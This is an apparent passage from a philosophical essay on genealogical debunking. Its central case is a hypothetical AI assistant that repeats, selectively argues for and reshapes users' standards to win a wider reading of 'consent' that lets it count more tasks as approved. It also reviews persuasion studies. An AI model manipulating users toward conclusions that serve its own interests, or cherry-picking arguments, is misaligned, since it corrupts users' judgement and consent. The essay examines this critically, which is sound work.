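In 1961, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction. This separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction if they had studied at Oxford and to reject it if they had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked it. Both groups knew the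 same arguments. Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* that this disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is sound.

Cohen was writing about beliefs that people have thought over and still find well supported. It troubled him that if he had gone to Harvard, he would have thought over the same arguments and found the opposite view well supported. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot sets out the argument Cohen built on this worry. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you lack good reason to prefer it. You lack such a reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival. Cohen thought that many people are in this position about beliefs they owe to their upbringing, and concluded that many of those beliefs are irrational. But he noted that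 we don't normally regard them that way, and ended by suggesting that we set the puzzle aside.

A user who accepts the revision claim about consent may be in a similar position. She finds the argument about unread clicks convincing, but she might have been convinced by the arguments for the narrow reading if she had talked to an assistant that gained from it. One difference is that Oxford had no obvious stake in the analytic-synthetic distinction, while the assistant stood to gain 30 tasks.

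### Having good reasons and believing for those reasons

Suppose DNA evidence proves that a defendant is guilty. A juror who has studied the evidence believes the defendant is guilty, but only because she dislikes his face. She has excellent reasons for her belief, but they aren't why she holds it. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification without doxastic justification.

People can be in the same position with a revision claim. There may be a good argument for the wider reading, and people may even know it, while something else explains why they accept the wider reading. Nothing we learn about the assistant's incentive makes the argument itself any weaker. What it can discredit is people's acceptance, and that depends on how the assistant brought the acceptance about. There are at least four possibilities:

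- The assistant pointed out the argument, and people assessed it for themselves.
- The assistant repeated the wider usage until people accepted it, and they learned the argument afterwards.
- People encountered both the argument and the repetition, and either would have been enough.
- The assistant also changed people's sense of which arguments are good.

### Pointing out an argument

Suppose the assistant mentions once that people approve requests without reading them. A user thinks about this for a week, looks back at her own approvals and decides that the wider reading would be better. She heard the argument because of the assistant's incentive, but she accepted it after thinking it through herself. The origin here discredits only the assistant's recommendation, which she shouldn't count as a further reason for the change.

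Vavova offers a principle that supports this verdict. She asks when we should doubt a belief because something irrelevant to its truth influenced it. We can't doubt every such belief, because these influences affect nearly everything we believe. In her main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video and then read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write that half of the participants saw subliminal cues in the video, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They can't tell you which group you were in.

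You can't reasonably reply that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been in the lucky half. You have evidence that your chance of being in the unlucky half was 50%. The experimenter, however, could dismiss the worry that somebody had primed *her*, because she has no evidence of it and it is only a possibility, like her being a brain in a vat.

Vavova proposes that you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Being mistaken includes being irrational or unreliable, as well as having a false belief. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments that led you to it. Vavova rejects a stricter principle, on which you should revise unless you have independent reason to think you are not mistaken, because nobody has independent reason to think they are not a brain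 in a vat, so the principle leads to general scepticism.

The choice between these principles matters for the user who thought about the argument for a week. Under the stricter one, she would have to doubt her conclusion until she could show the assistant hadn't affected her judgement. Under Vavova's, the debunker has to give her some reason to think it had. The assistant's incentive is a reason to distrust what it says, but not much of a reason to think she assessed its argument badly. Still, an assistant with that incentive may have kept other arguments from her.

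Vavova thinks Cohen probably did have to revise. Setting aside his views on the distinction, he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. The pattern of opinion showed that students' beliefs depended partly on their school, so at least one school was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He could have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that Quine was charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher uncritically. Similarly, a user might learn that the assistant promoting the narrow reading flattered people into agreeing and that hers did not. She would then have a reason to trust her own conclusion more, one that doesn't depend on which reading is better.

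### Repetition first, argument later

Now suppose the assistant never argues for the wider reading, and just keeps telling people that it has their consent for things they haven't approved. After a year, they are used to it. Then they come across the argument about unread clicks and think it is obviously right. If anyone asks why they accept the wider reading, they give that argument. The argument may be good, but they are probably wrong that it is why they accept the wider reading.

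Whether the origin still matters depends on what sustains the belief now. As Kahane's discussion of Marx showed, someone can adopt a view for a bad reason, look for better reasons and then hold it because of those. Researchers could test whether an argument sustains a belief by showing people a convincing objection to it. If 70 of 100 users accept the wider reading before they hear the argument, 72 after they hear it, and 69 after they see the objection, the argument has little effect on whether they accept it.

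The repetition might also have made the argument look better than it is. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) compares influences of this kind to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs pilots' judgement while leaving them feeling fine. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. She should become much less confident in her answer, even if she did the calculation perfectly.

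Elga thinks an irrelevant influence should lower your confidence if it puts you at risk of violating your own standards of reasoning. In one version of Cohen's story, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at both are too easily impressed by the local experts. Cohen should trust his conclusion less, because he may have accepted arguments that his own standards would reject. Users who suspect that a year of repetition has made a weak argument seem obvious should be cautious for the same reason.

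Ronald Dworkin would disagree, because he held that if you have good reasons for a belief, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing inclined you towards it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about how they came to believe something. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about which city is the capital.

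So the repetition discredits the users' acceptance of the argument and their sense that it is obvious, but not the argument itself, which someone who had never used the assistant might examine and find sound. The users may not be able to fix the problem by thinking harder. The narrator of *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* does some logic problems after an evening of drinking, then remembers that last time only half the answers were right, despite double-checking, and sensibly decides to finish in the morning. For the users, the equivalent might be several months without the assistant.

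### When either would have been enough

A user may have heard both the argument and the assistant's repetition of the wider usage over the same few months, and either might have been enough to convince her. If so, the repetition isn't the *only* reason she believes the revision claim, since the argument would have convinced her without it. She is like someone who took Joyce's Waterloo pill but had also read a history book, which is no less reliable because of the pill.

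The comparison works only if the argument would have convinced her because it was good. Suppose researchers give the argument to 100 people who have never heard the wider usage, and 60 accept it. They give another 100 an argument with a serious flaw, and 55 accept that. Then the fact that the good argument would have convinced her is only weak evidence that its quality mattered, since nearly any argument might have convinced her. If only 10 accept the flawed argument, her acceptance is much more likely to reflect the quality of the sound one, and she can discount the repetition and still be justified in accepting the wider usage.

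Even then, she may be too confident. If the argument warrants 70% confidence and the repetition has pushed her to 90%, the origin discredits the extra 20 points. But she may not know how much each contributed. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor causes some worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the discovery still gives the person a practical reason to re-examine the belief, and that seems the right response here.

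### When the AI also shapes people's standards

An assistant could also affect how people judge arguments in general. Suppose that over several years it teaches its users that rules should be judged mainly by how much time they save, and that valuing being asked for its own sake is sentimental. By this standard, the argument for the wider reading is excellent. The users apply the standard correctly, so rechecking their reasoning won't reveal a mistake.

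Elga's view seems to let them keep the belief. In his second version of Cohen's story, Oxford and Harvard teach different fundamental standards, and students at each school apply theirs perfectly. Learning this gives Cohen no evidence that he has violated his own standards. He might still reason that at least one school's standards are wrong, and that he has no independent reason to think his own school's aren't. Elga replies that anybody could reason in nearly the same way, because some coherent outlooks are unjustified and none of us has independent reason to think ours isn't one of them. Learning about the influence makes this general sceptical problem more vivid but doesn't strengthen it.

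Elga also argues that it must sometimes be reasonable to stand by a judgement that one owes to chance. He imagines parents who tossed a coin to decide whether their infant daughter Jill would get a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive to her. Years later they show her a film of the toss and the injection. Elga thinks it would be absurd to say that Jill could never reasonably conclude, however good the film was, that this had happened to her. Yet that would follow if no reasonable person could stand by her judgements while believing that a coin toss had determined how she would make them.

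In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends a similar view using permissivism, the claim that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational opinion. For example, palaeontologists with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs because they weigh it by different but reasonable standards. She compares two principles about when to doubt a belief. Under both, you set aside your reasoning about the question and consider how likely it was to go wrong. On one principle, you should lower your confidence if there was a significant chance of forming an *irrational* belief, and on the other, if there was a significant chance of forming a *false* one.

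The principles have different implications for someone who believes in God because she grew up in a religious community. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, then a religious or a secular upbringing would have given her a rational opinion, and only the principle about falsehood requires her to doubt it. Schoenfield argues that this principle is too demanding. Suppose a perfectly rational man considers the question alone in a cave, knowing that either answer would be rational. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting it to lead him to the true answer, so the principle requires him to give up his belief, even though no irrelevant influence has affected him. Anyone who accepts permissivism therefore has to reject the principle.

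This defence covers only part of the revision claim. The evidence on whether people read the requests they approve probably doesn't support opposite conclusions, but the considerations about how much it matters to be asked might support them.

Schoenfield also thinks the timing of the influence matters. Beliefs and standards acquired early in life shape much of what people think later, so they are unlikely to conflict with the rest. Cohen formed his view of the distinction as a graduate student, and it may have clashed with standards he already had. By this reasoning, a woman who took up the assistant's standard at 40 has more cause for concern. She might, for example, be furious if a neighbour borrowed her car without asking, on the grounds that she would have said yes. A young man who grew up with the assistant would find fewer such conflicts and could keep his belief more easily.

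It is odd that an AI's influence should count less against a belief when the AI shaped the believer earlier and more thoroughly. Schoenfield could reply that she is describing what it is rational for the young man to think, and that other people may still have good reason to object to what the assistant did. But Schechter's reply to Elga, *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, gives a reason for doubt that could also apply to the young man.

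Schechter points out that your standards may themselves require you to become less confident when you discover an irrelevant influence, even if you applied them perfectly before. Being reliable about a subject is a striking fact, and we generally prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories on which those facts are accidents. Suppose you believe that God gave you the correct standards because he wanted you to know the truth. It would be much more unsettling to believe that he tossed coins to choose your standards from many coherent sets, although in neither case do you have independent reason to think that they are correct. Elga's appeal to general scepticism can't explain this difference. Schechter's explanation is that in the coin-tossing case you have no account of why you would have got things right.

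The assistant's users have no such account either. They learned to care mainly about saved time because that standard lets more tasks count, which doesn't explain why it would be correct. Most of them also hold the familiar standard of being wary of advice from anyone who profits from it, so even Elga should allow the discovery to lower their confidence. This second standard is independent of the revision claim, so Vavova's principle gives the same result.

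The hard case is someone who learned even that from the assistant. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic-synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge whether he was mistaken, so her principle doesn't require him to revise. It also wouldn't require revision from someone who got all their standards from the assistant, since they would have no neutral standpoint from which to doubt any of them.

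### Reasonable but unjustified

Vavova, Elga and Schoenfield all ask how a person should respond to what she has learned. Srinivasan (2020) argues in *Radical Externalism* that a person can respond as well as anyone could and still not be justified. Externalists hold that justification depends partly on facts outside a person's mind, such as whether her belief came from a reliable process. Internalists deny this and hold that two people whose minds are alike have equally justified beliefs.

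Srinivasan gives the example of Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband regularly beats her and who believes she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends agree, nobody she knows has ever suggested otherwise, and she has thought about it thoroughly. Srinivasan argues that Radha is blameless but that her belief is excused rather than justified, because a patriarchal illusion has cut her off from the moral facts. J. L. Austin urged philosophers to distinguish excuses from justifications, and Srinivasan illustrates the difference with a driver who kills a dog while backing carefully out of a drive. The driver may have an excuse, but wasn't justified in killing the dog.

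If Srinivasan is right, users whose standards the assistant has distorted may be unjustified however carefully they reason, even before anyone traces the cause. The genealogy would then reveal a fault that already existed, whereas on the usual view, learning about the pill creates the fault.

Srinivasan's view can also protect a belief from a bad debunking argument. In her example, Charles, a new fellow of an Oxford college, comes from a working-class family and notices several classist incidents. The head of the college, who has a similar background, tells him they were harmless and that his upbringing has made him oversensitive. Charles can't explain why this is wrong, but he keeps his belief. Srinivasan thinks he is still justified because he is good at recognising classism. Kelp, who thinks that even a lie about a red light can undercut a belief, would presumably disagree. On Srinivasan's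 view, a user who is good at noticing when someone has bypassed her could still be justified in objecting to the wider reading, even if the assistant put her objection down to nostalgia.

The verdict on Radha may not carry over to consent. Srinivasan's examples involve "bad ideology", meaning widespread false beliefs that sustain social oppression, and an assistant that moves meetings without asking is not obviously oppressing anyone. She also considers a woman who wrongly believes, based on her own reflection and what her friends and family tell her, that she deserves the last slice of cake. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be more inclined to call this belief justified than Radha's. The users' case may seem closer to the cake example than to Radha's.

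Externalism also doesn't settle whether the assistant has distorted anyone's judgement, which is what the debunker and the users disagree about. And some beliefs that the assistant made true may be justified under externalism. Srinivasan discusses a man whose belief that his wife is submissive is true only because of how he treats her. She is inclined to say that his belief is justified, and that this is part of what is troubling about such cases. The users' belief that the assistant has consent for 90 tasks might be justified in the same way, but the revision claim would not be.

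### Rebuilding the case

People who have lost their justification for the revision claim may be able to get it back. *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* describes two ordinary ways to recover a belief after doubting it. If you doubt that you turned off the stove, you may remember wiping it just before you left, and you would have noticed if it had been on. If you doubt that your grandmother grew up in Massachusetts and can't remember anything relevant, you can reason that you probably believe it because a relative told you, and that your relatives would know.

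The second method won't help the users, because the best explanation of their belief is that they got it from the assistant. The first can help if the other beliefs they rely on came from somewhere else. In the paper's example of failure, someone who doubts her belief that there is no reincarnation can't recover it from her beliefs about religious texts or about what happens to the mind at death, because all of these beliefs come from the same upbringing. The users therefore need to work out which of their supporting beliefs came from the assistant. These might include the beliefs that hardly anyone reads requests and that the assistant nearly always guesses correctly.

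Researchers with no stake in the answer could then test those beliefs. For example, with volunteers' permission, they could mix 50 requests that nobody would knowingly approve into a month of ordinary ones. If the volunteers approve 40 of the 50, that is evidence that people don't read requests, whatever the assistant gained from its argument. The researchers could also compare the assistant's guesses with what people say when asked directly. People who have rarely used the assistant could help judge how much being asked matters.

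The rebuilt case can include the assistant's original argument. Vavova's principle requires people to set that argument aside only while they work out whether their judgement has gone wrong. Once researchers have confirmed its premises, and people whom the assistant hasn't influenced find the reasoning sound, the argument's strength no longer depends on the assistant. The rebuilt case may support less than the assistant proposed, though. Perhaps it supports counting hypothetical agreement for the 22 of the 30 extra tasks that users could easily reverse, but not for the 8 that involve payments.

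Sometimes there is no independent evidence to be had, particularly about values. *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* suggests that people may then be able to keep the belief anyway, depending on how confident they are once they set it aside. Suppose you would be exactly 50% confident. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between your confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. At 50%, your penalty is 0.25 either way. If you return to 80% confidence because of an influence unrelated to the truth, your expected penalty is higher:

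$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8)^2 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.8)^2 = 0.34$$

You should therefore stay at 50%. But people who set aside a religious or moral belief often have no definite degree of confidence in it. The paper argues that caring about accuracy then gives them no reason to prefer having no opinion, so they may return to the belief if they feel inclined to. However, the same reasoning would permit the opposite belief. Being permitted to hold a belief may be enough for a private view on reincarnation, but a revision claim is about what a whole community ought to do, and people who disagree could reasonably ask for a stronger justification.

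Even if researchers rebuild a strong case for the change, it justifies only the people whose acceptance comes to depend on it. If 1,000 users accept the wider reading of the concept and 50 of them read the research, the other 950 are no better justified until they hear about it. They could then rely on the researchers' word, as most of us do in science.

The rebuilt case also doesn't excuse how the change came about. If the police search a house illegally and find the murder weapon, the weapon may show that the suspect is guilty, but the search was still illegal. The assistant's repetition would have spread the wider reading even if the research had later gone against it. Users who went along with it have an excuse because they had no reason to suspect anything, but a company that knew about the incentive and did nothing does not. The company is more like the juror, because there turned out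 to be good reasons for what it allowed, but they weren't why it allowed it.

The users never had a proper chance to decide whether to accept the change. If the company replies that no harm was done, since users would have agreed had someone shown them the research at the start, it is treating hypothetical agreement as consent.

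## How much is an argument worth when an interested AI selected it?

An assistant that gains from a wider reading of "consent" has an incentive to tell users about people clicking "agree" without reading, and to leave out whatever counts against that reading of the word. Everything it tells users may be true, but they hear only one side, so how much its argument should persuade them depends partly on how the assistant chose it.

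### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. There are signs of which box it is in, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, but no sign is certain. The owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

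The bidding settled the conclusion, so the bottom line is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer would list all the signs first and then write down, say, an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. That figure is evidence about the boxes, because different signs would have led to a different figure.

The assistant's recommendation is like the arguer's bottom line, since the assistant would recommend whichever reading let more tasks count. But its argument also contains facts. People do approve requests without reading them, just as box B does have a blue stamp. In his post *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that when someone tells you true things but not everything, you should take into account their rule for choosing what to report, as well as the reported fact.

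His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends heavily on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, it is about 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is about 6%. If the speaker wants you to think that the coin favours heads, and names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is about 59%.

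### Ten searches and one argument

The same reasoning applies to the revision claim. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the wider reading of "consent" would be an improvement. An honest researcher then searches once for a convincing argument in its favour. Even a bad revision may have something to be said for it, so suppose the search succeeds with probability 0.8 if the revision is good and 0.2 if it is bad. If the researcher finds an argument, the user should raise her probability to 80%:

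$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Now suppose an AI makes ten independent searches and shows her only a success. If the revision is good, all ten searches fail with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so the AI will almost always have something to show. If the revision is bad, all ten fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so the AI will still have something to show 89% of the time. Seeing its argument should raise her probability only to about 53%:

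$$\frac{1 - 0.2^{10}}{(1 - 0.2^{10}) + (1 - 0.8^{10})} \approx 0.53$$

The AI's argument might be word for word the one that the honest researcher would have found. It is worth less because she would probably have seen some such argument even if the revision were bad. The effect grows with the number of searches:

| Searches | Chance of a success if the revision is good | Chance of a success if it is bad | Her probability after seeing an argument |
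|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

She usually won't know how many searches the AI made. If she thinks one and ten are equally likely, its argument should raise her probability to about 62%. The figures also depend on the searches being independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, ten searches are more like one, and the argument keeps more of its value.

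Training can select an argument before the conversation begins, as it did when Howe and Carroll trained models on their own highest-scoring answers. An assistant trained this way may produce its argument without considering any others. But the argument may still have been selected from many attempts, and neither the user nor the assistant can tell how many.

### What to infer from silence

If the user knows that the AI made ten searches and has nothing to show her, she should conclude that the revision is almost certainly bad. The economist Paul Milgrom generalized this inference in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and wants a customer to buy as much as possible. The salesman can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it. Milgrom proves that if the customer always acts on her best interpretation of the salesman's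 report, then in equilibrium the salesman will disclose everything relevant to her decision.

To see why, suppose product quality ranges from 1 to 10, with each level equally common, and no salesman discloses it. Customers will assume the average, 5.5, so salesmen with products of quality 6 or more do better by disclosing. Silence then means a quality from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or 5 disclose too. This continues until customers take silence to mean the worst possible quality.

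The result depends on the customer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom says the model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests making the amount of data uncertain instead, but doesn't pursue this. The assistant's users are in that harder situation. If a user knew that the assistant had made ten searches and would have shown her every argument it found, seeing only one would be strong evidence against the revision, because ten searches would find eight arguments on average for a good revision. She can't draw this conclusion if she doesn't know how many searches it made.

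Milgrom also considers a customer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. This suggests asking the assistant for several arguments. If it made ten searches and can show five different successes, the user should raise her probability to about 97%, since a bad revision would yield that many only 3% of the time. But if it made 100 searches, five successes are almost no evidence, since a bad revision would yield about 20. Asking for more arguments therefore helps only if something limits how many searches the AI can make.

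### Adding an independent critic

It may be more useful for someone else to look for objections. Suppose an independent critic finds a serious objection with probability 0.2 if the revision is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The user has already seen the argument that the AI selected from ten searches, and the critic then reports finding nothing. Her probability rises from 53% to about 75%:

$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.8}{0.53 \times 0.8 + 0.47 \times 0.3} \approx 0.75$$

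If the critic does find a serious objection, it falls to about 24%. So in this example the critic's report matters much more than the AI's argument, whether or not the critic finds an objection.

However, the absence of published objections is evidence only if a critic has looked for them. The critic also needs to be good at spotting what the AI left out. Suppose the critic is another copy of the same assistant, which finds a serious objection with probability 0.2 if the revision is good and only 0.3 if it is bad. A report that it found nothing then raises the user's probability that the revision is good to only about 56%.

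Adding sources can even backfire. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies people who have evidence and want to influence a listener. When disclosing evidence is costly, each may disclose less if the others disclose more, and under some conditions the listener ends up worse off than with fewer sources. A consumer group that has to pay for a study of unread requests might do the same, so users can't assume that a critic's evidence will simply add to what they already have.

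### When the source stops mattering

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's posts, explains when we should judge an argument on its merits, whoever gives it. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first it is reasonable to believe Barry more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and their references check out, Barry has at most a minor advantage.

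The argument has *screened off* the source, which means that once you know the argument, learning who gave it doesn't change the probability that the claim is true:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument}, \text{source}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change it.

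The source of an argument stops mattering altogether only if you can check the argument completely and it leaves out nothing relevant. A mathematical proof can meet both conditions. If you can check every step, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or what they gained from it, because nothing they left out could make a valid proof invalid. In the example above, each search had a 0.2 chance of finding a convincing argument for a bad revision, so an interested AI could find one by searching repeatedly. A false theorem has no valid proof, so the chance of finding one is zero however many times the AI searches.

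Arguments about concepts can often meet the first condition at least partly. For example, researchers could check whether people read the requests they approve. But these arguments rarely meet the second condition, because whether a community ought to change a concept depends on all the effects of the change, and nobody has a complete list of them. The word "consent" also applies to surgery, sex and contracts, so an argument based on calendar entries may omit the uses where a wider reading would do the most harm. The wider reading also has to be better than alternatives such as standing permissions, and an assistant that gains from the wider reading has no incentive to mention them. The argument may also omit questions about values, such as whether it matters to be asked when you would have said yes. A user who has never thought about that question is unlikely to notice that the assistant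 didn't raise it.

Even an honest source can leave things out by accident. Yudkowsky says that we can never completely stop relying on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. The economist Robin Hanson commented under the post that people rarely give a full technical case, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. An interested source may also know of counterevidence and deliberately withhold it.

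It is still unreasonable to ignore every argument from an interested source. *The Bottom Line* warns against using the point about clever arguers to dismiss conclusions one dislikes, and notes that even the cleverest arguer may point out that the sun is shining. Yudkowsky adds in the later post that people who already know a debate well probably know the best arguments on their own side. They learn nothing new from an opponent's failure to mention those arguments, and the opponent's facts still count. A doctor who has dealt with disputes about consent for twenty years can therefore take the assistant's argument more or less at face value, but someone who has only ever heard the assistant's side should be more careful.

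### What happens when AIs try to persuade

The worked example assumes that the AI's arguments are sound, if incomplete. The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that this assumption may be too generous. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. A model with web access also checked 466,769 of the AIs' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

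Hackenburg and colleagues tested a treatment much like making ten searches and showing the best result. They trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told the models to be less accurate.

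Elsewhere in the experiment, too, AIs were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and methods that increased the number of claims tended to reduce their accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

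False claims don't seem to have made these AIs persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly more. They therefore think the inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of whatever made the AIs persuasive than the reason they were persuasive. If that is right, an assistant whose training rewards winning people over could become less accurate without any tendency to prefer false claims.

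Requiring an AI to be accurate would help in some cases. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people are not inherently harder for an AI to mislead than to inform. But telling the AI to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This may be because few true statements support a typical conspiracy theory. The same instruction would probably make less difference with "consent", where plenty of true statements support either reading.

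An AI can also mislead people by selecting among true claims, and checking claims one at a time won't detect this. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails, enough for someone who reports only the tails to convince people that the coin nearly always lands tails. Similarly, an assistant that usually guessed wrong about what its users wanted could still truthfully describe 100 delighted users.

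People make some allowance for selection if someone warns them about it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that AIs can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present it selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. Telling them as well which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

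It is hard to say whether halving the argument's effect is the right discount. In the worked example, an honest researcher's argument raises the user's probability by 30 points and the AI's raises it by about 3, so she should discount the AI's argument by about 90%. Those figures are invented, but they suggest that halving is too little for an AI that searches widely. It might be too much for one that doesn't. Orchinik and Rand leave open how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything an AI tells them. Users of a real assistant may also get no warning, because its developer may not know that it gains from one reading of a word.

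### Human advocates select arguments too

One objection is that people do this too. Lawyers and lobbyists look for arguments that suit their clients, and philosophers for arguments that suit theories they have already published. Bybee's memo on torture left out a case that counted against his definition. The calculation above doesn't depend on the searcher being an AI, so a lobbyist's argument would deserve the same discount if the lobbyist made ten searches and showed only the best result.

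The objection is correct, but it means that many human arguments are worth less than they appear, not that the AI's argument is worth more than 53%. Selection by humans and selection by an AI also differ in degree, and most of the differences make selection by an AI more of a problem.

Searching for arguments takes an AI very little time. A lobbyist may need a week to develop an argument and will probably stop after finding a few good ones, while an AI can draft and discard dozens in a minute.

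AIs can also present what they find more effectively than people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AIs shifted them by 4.6 points more. After further coaching, the debaters still lost to the AI, but they tied with it when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed.

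The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across people and AIs, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

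If each claim came from an honest search, people could reasonably find 37 claims more convincing than 12. But an AI that can search almost without limit could produce 37 claims for either side, so the number of claims is a poor guide to which side is right. People who are used to human advocates may not have adjusted to this.

These effects fade, though. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation about "consent" would probably have little lasting effect. But an assistant that people use every day can repeat its case whenever the question comes up, which few lobbyists can do.

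An assistant may also have earned people's trust by being useful in other ways. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of being helpful raised AI persuaders' success rate from 74% to 90%, but human persuaders' rate only from 50% to 51%. Having seen an assistant book hundreds of tables without a mistake is a good reason to trust it with restaurant bookings, but not with a question where its incentives differ from the user's.

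Human advocates also tend to face opposition. In court, the prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present whatever the other leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two options, but less so for questions with many sides. Public debates about words often work in a similar way. Livestock farmers and makers of plant-based food, for example, can each point out what the other has omitted about "burger". A user talking privately to her assistant hears from nobody on the other side. If millions of people use the same assistant, they may all miss the same objection.

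An AI's selection of arguments is in one respect easier to deal with than a lobbyist's. Nobody can inspect all the arguments a lobbyist considered and rejected, but a developer could record every draft an assistant produced and let outside critics read them. This would partly meet Milgrom's condition that the customer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The record would not cover selection during training, so researchers would need something like the incentive-swap test to detect it.

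## When does the history of a concept vindicate it?

Learning where a concept came from can also make people more confident in it, even if its origin is unimpressive. Queloz (2022), in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, observes that genealogies usually trace something people admire, such as justice or knowledge, to something more mundane, such as self-interest or a practical need. A mundane origin doesn't by itself discredit the thing unless we assume that admirable things must have admirable origins. James Watson admitted that he looked for the structure of DNA largely because he wanted to be famous, but he wanted to be famous for finding it. His ambition therefore gave him a reason to get it right, whereas the assistant's incentive gives it no similar reason to get the concept of consent right.

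### Hume on justice

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks how people came to have rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property, and why they regard following those rules as a virtue.

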